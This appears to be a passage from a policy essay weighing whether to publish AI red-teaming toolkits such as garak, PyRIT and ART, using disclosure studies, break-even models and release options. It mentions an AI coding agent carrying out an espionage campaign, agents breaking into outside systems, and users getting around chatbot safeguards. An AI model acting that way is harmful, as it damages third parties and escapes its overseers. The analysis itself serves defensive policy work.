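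*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) supports early access for defenders with a mathematical model of AI releases. In the model, defenders' welfare depends on the gap between their AI capability and the attackers', not on the level the two share. If both sides receive the same AI at once, defenders have to keep improving just to maintain their position. Releasing it to defenders first gives them a protective lead. The result is about AI models in general, and its capability estimates come from a panel of language models, so it can't be used to determine how long a head start defenders would need with a new garak probe.

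A head start also ends when someone else finds the flaw. *SoK* reports that three parties disclosed the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks, and that exploitation attempts began before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Attackers may also rediscover chatbot attacks quickly. One factor in the model from Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) is how much an attacker learns from each attack, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). Someone who can easily send a chatbot hundreds of messages and read every reply can learn a lot, so hiding an attack tool may not delay attackers for long.

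Someone also has to decide who gets early access. Large banks probably would, while a small charity with a chatbot might not. Rapid7 (2012) complained that companies selling exploits only to chosen customers impose their own values on society, and called open source an equaliser. Rapid7 owned Metasploit, so it stood to benefit from this argument, but the complaint applies to any scheme that leaves out weaker defenders. Secrecy would probably do more harm than good if nobody published anything. This is much less certain when the alternative to full publication is a delay of a few months or a paper without code.

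### A break-even calculation

A small model with invented numbers can show what the argument depends on. Suppose 1,000 organisations each run a system with one exploitable flaw. Before a toolkit comes out, 5% of them test their systems, and afterwards 30% do. Testing always finds the flaw, but organisations fix only half the flaws they find. Attackers choose targets at random, and an attack succeeds whenever the flaw is still there.

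If t is the share of systems tested and f the share of discovered flaws fixed, then

vulnerable systems = 1,000 × (1 − t · f).

Before publication, the organisations fix 25 of the 1,000 systems, leaving 975 vulnerable. After publication, they fix 150 in total, leaving 850. If attackers target each system once, successful attacks fall from 975 to 850. Attackers would have to increase their activity by 975 ÷ 850 − 1 ≈ 14.7% to bring the total back to 975, so publication reduces successful attacks only if activity rises by less than that.

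| Share of discovered flaws fixed | Vulnerable before | Vulnerable after | Break-even rise in attack activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 995 | 970 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 975 | 850 | 14.7% |
| 90% | 955 | 730 | 30.8% |

The threshold is twelve times as high when organisations fix 90% of the flaws as when they fix 10%. A toolkit can therefore draw in many new attackers and still do good if the flaws it targets are routinely patched, but if few owners can fix them, even a small increase in attackers can outweigh the benefit. The threshold also falls when repairs don't last. If a fifth of the repairs in the 50% case failed against a second attack, the threshold would drop from 14.7% to 11.4%.

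The model leaves out attackers' search for weak targets. When one bank repairs its chatbot, they may move to another, and successful attacks may hardly fall. It also leaves out the possibility that a toolkit makes each attack more likely to work. If attackers make 10% more attempts and each is 10% more likely to succeed, successful attacks against the same systems rise by 21%, well past the middle threshold. Nor does the model include timing, although attackers can use a tool on the day it appears and a repair may take months. It treats every system as equally valuable, and it attributes all the new testing to publication, though some might have happened with private tools.

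It also assumes that attackers already know how to exploit every flaw, but a published tool may help them find flaws too. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens as both sides invest more in a conflict. In their simple models, including one of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment favours attackers at first, but defenders once it is high enough.

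A simplified version shows why. Suppose a tool gives each side the same chance p of finding any given flaw, the two search independently, and defenders fix everything they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss, a share of

p × (1 − p).

This share is 9% when p is 10%, 25% when p is 50%, and 9% again when p is 90%. Improving both sides equally therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later.

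The turning point depends on what share of known flaws defenders fix. If they fix only half of what they find, the attackers' share becomes p × (1 − p/2), which keeps rising until both sides find every flaw, so better tools for everyone would always leave attackers with more flaws to use. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's work to "trailing-edge" organisations, which are closer to this case because they are slow to patch.

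Two people can agree that garak helps both a bank and a fraud ring and still disagree about whether NVIDIA should publish it. To settle the matter, they would need to know how much extra testing publication causes, what share of the discovered flaws owners fix, how quickly they fix them and how long the fixes last. They would also need to know how many more attacks publication causes, how it changes the share of attacks that succeed and how much harm each success does, counting only what attackers could not have done without the tool. Nobody has measured all of these for AI systems. For cybersecurity in general, *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (Schneier, 2025) welcomed a project that has begun to list indicators of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and that wants companies to report them over time.

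## Who uses published attack tools, and how their publishers limit misuse

Nobody has counted the attacks on AI systems that free toolkits have made possible. For ordinary software, researchers have measured how attacks change after a flaw or an exploit becomes public, and have identified which groups use published hacking tools. There is less evidence on AI systems, and it consists mainly of individual cases and expert judgement.

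### Attacks after a flaw or an exploit becomes public

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares attacks on software flaws that researchers made public immediately with attacks on flaws that they first reported privately. Their LSE Business Review article describes the data as 2.4 billion alerts at 960 firms from intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for signs of attack.

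After an immediate announcement, attacks started sooner and reached more firms, especially when many other flaws were coming out. But they also ended sooner, and their total number was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham reason that attackers stop using a flaw once it no longer works, so the announcement must also have made firms protect themselves sooner. They therefore don't conclude that private reporting is better. In an earlier paper, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), they found slightly fewer attacks after immediate disclosure.

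The 960 firms in the earlier paper were clients of a US security company, and the later paper seems to use the same firms. Firms that pay for protection probably react to an announcement faster than most, so the totals may not be equal for other firms. A course summary by Bhattacharya dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007. The study also covers the announcement of flaws, not the release of ready-made attack code.

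*Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) examined exploit code. Kenna Security, which sells vulnerability management software, commissioned the report from Cyentia, the research firm that had asked for data on early exploits. The report analyses almost 60,000 vulnerabilities catalogued between 2017 and 2020, using repair records from nearly 500 organisations and attack detections from the security company Fortinet.

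Cyentia tested three possible effects of releasing exploit code before a patch:

- Owners might repair their systems sooner. In fact, repairs took an average of 63 days when the code came first and 53 days when the patch did.
- Defenders might detect attacks sooner. But detection signatures, the patterns that security software looks for, tended to appear later when the code came first.
- Attackers might strike sooner. Attacks did come earlier, by an average of 98 days.

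Kenna concludes that early release harms defenders and says it has ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days. These claims are too strong, because the result depends partly on the starting dates used. Cyentia timed attacks from the release of the patch and repairs from the publication of the flaw. A late patch would therefore make attacks look earlier and repairs look slower, even if attackers and administrators behaved as usual.

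The report also found that, among exploited flaws, those with public exploit code attracted nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without it, across six times as many organisations. The code may not have caused most of this difference, because people have more reason to write exploit code for widely used software or for flaws that criminals are already attacking.

In Kenna's data, public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Attackers had therefore exploited 20% of the flaws with public code (1.3 ÷ 6.5) and about 2.6% of the others (2.4 ÷ 93.5). Flaws with public code were roughly eight times as likely to have been exploited, but four in five of them had no recorded attack.

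Both studies suggest that openness makes attacks happen sooner. They give much less reason to think that it increases the total number of attacks, since Mitra and Ransbotham found no increase and Kenna's comparison can't separate the effect of the code from the effect of which flaws were chosen.

How much an early attack matters depends on how quickly flaws are fixed, which varied widely. Organisations fixed half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but took around 900 days for Linux and SAP software. Kenna attributes the faster repairs to Google's and Microsoft's automatic updates and coordinated disclosure. A centrally run chatbot is more like the Google and Microsoft products, while a model that people have downloaded is more like the Linux and SAP software.

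Attacks on AI systems differ from software exploits in two ways. A software exploit usually works on every unpatched copy of a program, so criminals can scan the whole internet for victims. An evasion attack on a bank's own fraud classifier has to fit that classifier, which makes a library such as ART less immediately profitable for them. But prompt injection has no complete fix, so a published technique may stay useful for years.

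### Which groups borrow published tools

In 2020 Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, looked for published hacking tools inside real malware. He compiled open-source attack libraries in many ways and searched Intezer's malware database for the resulting code patterns (Litvak, 2020, in *VB2020*). This can reveal a borrowed library even if the malware's maker has removed the library's name. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from existing reports. That makes 109, but ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives the total as 129.

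Litvak found that attackers at every skill level, from ransomware gangs to government agencies, used borrowed tools. The least skilled groups copied code without understanding it and often left incriminating text in place. More capable criminals adapted the tools, and the most sophisticated groups, many of them state-sponsored, built them into their own software.

A skilled attacker can get cover from a public tool even if it adds no new ability. Turla, one of the most capable groups, used Metasploit for two years to make its first entry into victims' systems. If the intrusion failed, investigators found only traces of a program that anybody could have used. A state-sponsored group might value garak's published prompts for the same reason, since they look like any tester's work.

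Some published tools attracted few attackers. Criminals tended to ignore published programs for stealing passwords, and ZDNet attributes this to the better ones available on underground forums. They also rarely adopted tools that required a deeper understanding to use, even powerful ones.

These results show that publishing attack tools equips attackers as well as testers, but not how many attacks would have failed without the tools. Litvak didn't try to measure the benefit to defenders. He told The Daily Swig that hard data on it was missing, though he doubted the value of publishing remote-access programs that contain everything an intruder needs.

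### What attackers do to AI systems

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that security staff have therefore given defences little priority. Researchers had long assumed that attackers would use mathematics much like their own. One of the paper's examples is the team's study of phishing pages in which attackers had cropped or blurred images. The team included people from two universities, Meta, Norton and the AI security company Robust Intelligence.

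*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same argument to machine-learning systems that detect network intrusions. An outsider normally can't read such a system's gradients or send it test queries, so the paper considers blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model, the more practical attack. This conclusion is based on reasoning about what attackers can access, and the paper adds no new observations of attackers.

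Criminals' preference for simple tactics, such as blurring a logo to fool an image classifier, is less reassuring for chatbots, because typing a misleading sentence is the normal way to attack a language model. Much of what garak and PyRIT contain is text that a person could have written. The finding that criminals avoid gradients is therefore more reassuring about ART's most mathematical attacks than about these newer toolkits.

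ATLAS lists published attack code as something an attacker may obtain. MITRE's *Adversarial AI Attack Implementations* (AML.T0016.000) warns that adversaries can weaponise research libraries such as CleverHans, ART and Foolbox. The entry of the same name in insidejob's copy of the catalogue grades the technique "realized", meaning that a threat actor has used it in a real incident, but PromptRiskDB's *Adversarial AI Attacks* grades developing one's own attack only as "demonstrated".

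The entry is too broad to establish that criminals borrow attacks on AI more often than they invent them, although the two grades seem to suggest it. It also covers tools that weren't designed for attacking AI, so one incident involving an ordinary hacking program could account for the grade. The definition describes no criminal use of ART and doesn't mention garak or PyRIT. The two grades also come from unofficial copies, which may date from different releases.

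In the most recent overview, *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion close to that of Apruzzese and colleagues. They drew on 23 experts to work out what a report of an attack on an AI agent should contain. They find relatively few documented operational incidents, and write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks on a model.

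However, the studies that Pustozerova and colleagues cite for attackers' preference for easier methods date from 2023 and 2024, before most companies had deployed agents. They also say that attacks and incidents involving agents are increasing, and they list catalogued flaws in commercial assistants, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio and GitHub Copilot. These entries show that attacks were possible but don't establish that criminals carried them out. The evidence suggests that known attackers have mostly had easier options, though this could change as agents gain access to money and email.

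### Why a lack of reports proves little

Criminals could regularly use a published toolkit without any of their attacks being publicly linked to it. For that link to become public, the victim has to notice the attack, identify the tool and publish the finding. Suppose, using invented figures for illustration, that victims notice a fifth of attacks made with the toolkit, identify the tool in a fifth of those and publish half of what they identify. Each attack then has a 2% chance of producing a public report (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5), and if criminals made 50 such attacks in a year, there would be about a 36% chance of no reports (0.98⁵⁰).

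Identifying the tool is probably the hardest step. Litvak could find borrowed libraries because malware carries them onto the victim's computer. ART and garak run on the attacker's own computer, and the victim receives only altered payments or hostile messages. The bank could search its chatbot's logs for garak's published prompts, which would catch an attacker who sent them unchanged. PyRIT would be much harder to recognise because its attacking model can write new messages each time.

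The records are also incomplete. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and identified 12 real-world attacks that ATLAS had not documented. That count is imprecise, however, because it includes Tek Fog, an app said to distort public opinion in India, possibly with the help of a language model. That would be an attack that uses AI rather than an attack on an AI system.

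Better reporting may take years. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, no security reporting standard exists for agents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but the EU has postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act also requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but an attacker who slowly corrupts an agent's memory might go unnoticed until after the logs have been deleted.

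Some victims also have reasons not to report attacks. Full logs can contain customers' data and trade secrets, and experts in Pustozerova and colleagues' study warn that attackers could target the reporting system.

### Attackers who use AI against ordinary software

Reports of "AI attacks" often describe criminals using a chatbot to break into conventional computer systems. These reports are good evidence about the misuse of AI, but offer little about the misuse of toolkits that attack AI.

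The largest of these datasets comes from Anthropic. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each account did to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary intrusions. Most of the actors (560, or 67%) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network (lateral movement).

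Guru and colleagues score each actor's risk from 0 to 100. The share rated medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They state that the number of such actors is growing, but the 832 accounts can't establish this, because Anthropic selected accounts it had enough detail to classify and its detection methods improved during the year. The scores are Anthropic's own and cover only people it caught misusing its model.

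In one case that did involve published tools, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 ran Claude Code, the company's coding agent, on Kali Linux and connected it to open-source penetration-testing programs. The agent carried out many stages of an espionage campaign by itself, and the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The penetration-testing programs attack ordinary networks, so the case isn't evidence about ART or garak, but it shows that a tool's makers can't assume a person will operate it.

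The difficulty of using a tool may no longer protect against misuse as well as it once did. Litvak's attackers avoided tools that were hard to understand, but an AI agent can read the manual for them. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between an actor's technical skill and the rest of the risk score. AI may also make published tools matter less, since a criminal who can ask a model to write an attack program has less need to download one. Nobody has measured whether this effect is larger than the effect of making difficult tools easier to use.

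Some of the banned users may have had to get around Claude's safeguards first. That would be a misuse attack in NIST's sense, and therefore an attack on an AI system, but the ATT&CK mapping covers what they did to other people's computers. Pustozerova and colleagues mention incidents in which the AI companies' own agents broke into outside systems. These incidents belong in neither group, because no criminal was directing the agents.

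### What publishers can do, and what it costs

A publisher can limit who receives a tool, when they receive it or how they may use it.

| Release choice | What it withholds from attackers | What it costs defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Full openness | Nothing | Any head start over attackers |
| Delayed publication | New attacks, for a time | Testing for those attacks, if they are outside the early group |
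| Paid access | The tool, if they can't or won't pay | The price, and outside scrutiny of the tool |
| Vetted access | The tool, if they fail the check | Waiting, paperwork and mistaken refusals |
| Coordinated disclosure | Details of a flaw until its maker can respond | Knowledge of the flaw in the meantime |
| Restrictive licence | Legal permission to misuse the tool | Legal review, and doubt about which tests are allowed |

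Mozilla's 0DIN scanner combines several of these measures. Mozilla built it on garak and open-sourced the code in 2026. The free edition includes 185 probes, of which 179 are community probes covering 35 families of weakness and six come from Mozilla's bug bounty programme. Nearly 500 more, whose techniques are not yet public, go only to customers of the paid edition. Users of the free edition therefore get a little over a quarter of the collection and lack the newest probes. Mozilla plans to release more probes over time and offers companies free assessments, which reduces the disadvantage to those that can't pay.

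The delay protects everyone only if somebody uses it to repair the affected systems. Mozilla reports that the six bounty techniques worked against real AI systems before it "closed the loop". If that phrase means the developers had repaired those systems, publishing the probes later gave defenders a useful test at little risk. If some systems remained exposed, paying customers got a warning that other owners did not. Mozilla also has a commercial reason to keep the paid collection large, so both customers and non-customers would benefit from a set date for each release.

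Charging for a tool does not reliably keep attackers from using it. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for simulating intrusions, and Recorded Future found that servers running unaltered copies made up 13.5% of the malware control servers it identified in 2020. Some of these may have belonged to legitimate testers. Unit 42's *When Pentest Tools Go Brutal* describes malicious use of another commercial tool, Brute Ratel. When somebody uploaded a sample containing it to VirusTotal, all 56 security products that checked the file classified it as harmless. Security vendors can study open tools and write detection signatures for them, as Litvak did, but may never have seen a restricted one.

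Vetting checks the users themselves rather than their ability to pay. Anthropic now blocks some requests outright on its most capable models, such as those for developing ransomware. For riskier requests that both attackers and defenders might make, it has a Cyber Verification Program that lets approved defenders continue their work. Vetting can hinder defenders most in an emergency, when they have no time to apply. Hugging Face had a similar problem when safeguards blocked the model it wanted to use to investigate its own breach. Vetting also works much better for a model on the developer's servers than for a downloadable toolkit, because one approved user can give others a copy of the toolkit.

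Coordinated disclosure has the best support from the software studies, at least for flaws that someone can patch. Kenna Security recommends leaving extra time between the patch and the exploit code, and praises Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, for allowing 30 more days before it publishes full details. This is harder to do for a jailbreak that works on several developers' models, because the researcher has to warn all of them and they may have no complete fix. Waiting for one could mean waiting indefinitely, so a deadline is needed even more than in ordinary software. During the wait, a bank that rents one of the models would not know about the jailbreak, though it might have limited what its chatbot could do if it had.

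Licences do the least to stop criminals. Mozilla released 0DIN under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for. A stricter licence could forbid attacks on a system without its owner's permission, and might give the publisher grounds to sue a careless company. But a fraud ring would ignore it, and a bank's lawyers would have to read it before the bank could start testing.

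Publishers can also change the tool itself, and Litvak suggests making attack code harder to use or adding unusual values that defenders can recognise. Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows credentials, forges login tickets that last ten years by default, a conspicuous sign of its use. An AI toolkit could put a similar marker in its prompts. A skilled attacker would delete the marker, but the groups that copy code without reading it might not. Honest testers would also have to remove it, or a chatbot might pass the test by recognising it. Making the tools harder to use would defeat much of the purpose of Counterfit, BlackIce and Dreadnode's agent.

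Publishing all of a tool's code raises a different problem when the tool also finds targets. Help Net Security's *20 open-source cybersecurity tools to keep your team ready for anything* describes AIMap, which searches the whole internet for exposed AI servers and connections to agents' tools. Many of these have no password or limit on use. AIMap identifies each system, scores its exposure and can run attack tests against authorised targets. It can therefore supply a list of systems to attack, which users of ART and garak have to find themselves. The restriction to authorised targets depends on the user's honesty, because anyone with the source code can remove a check.

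Yet an exposed server is one of the easier weaknesses to fix. If the bank discovers that a developer left a test chatbot open to the internet, it can add a password or switch the server off the same day. Restricting AIMap would make forgotten servers harder for the bank to find, while criminals could still write their own scanners. The release of AIMap most endangers owners who don't know they have an exposed server and have never heard of the tool. AIMap's publishers could notify the owners of the servers it finds, but identifying and contacting thousands of them would take far more work than publishing the code.
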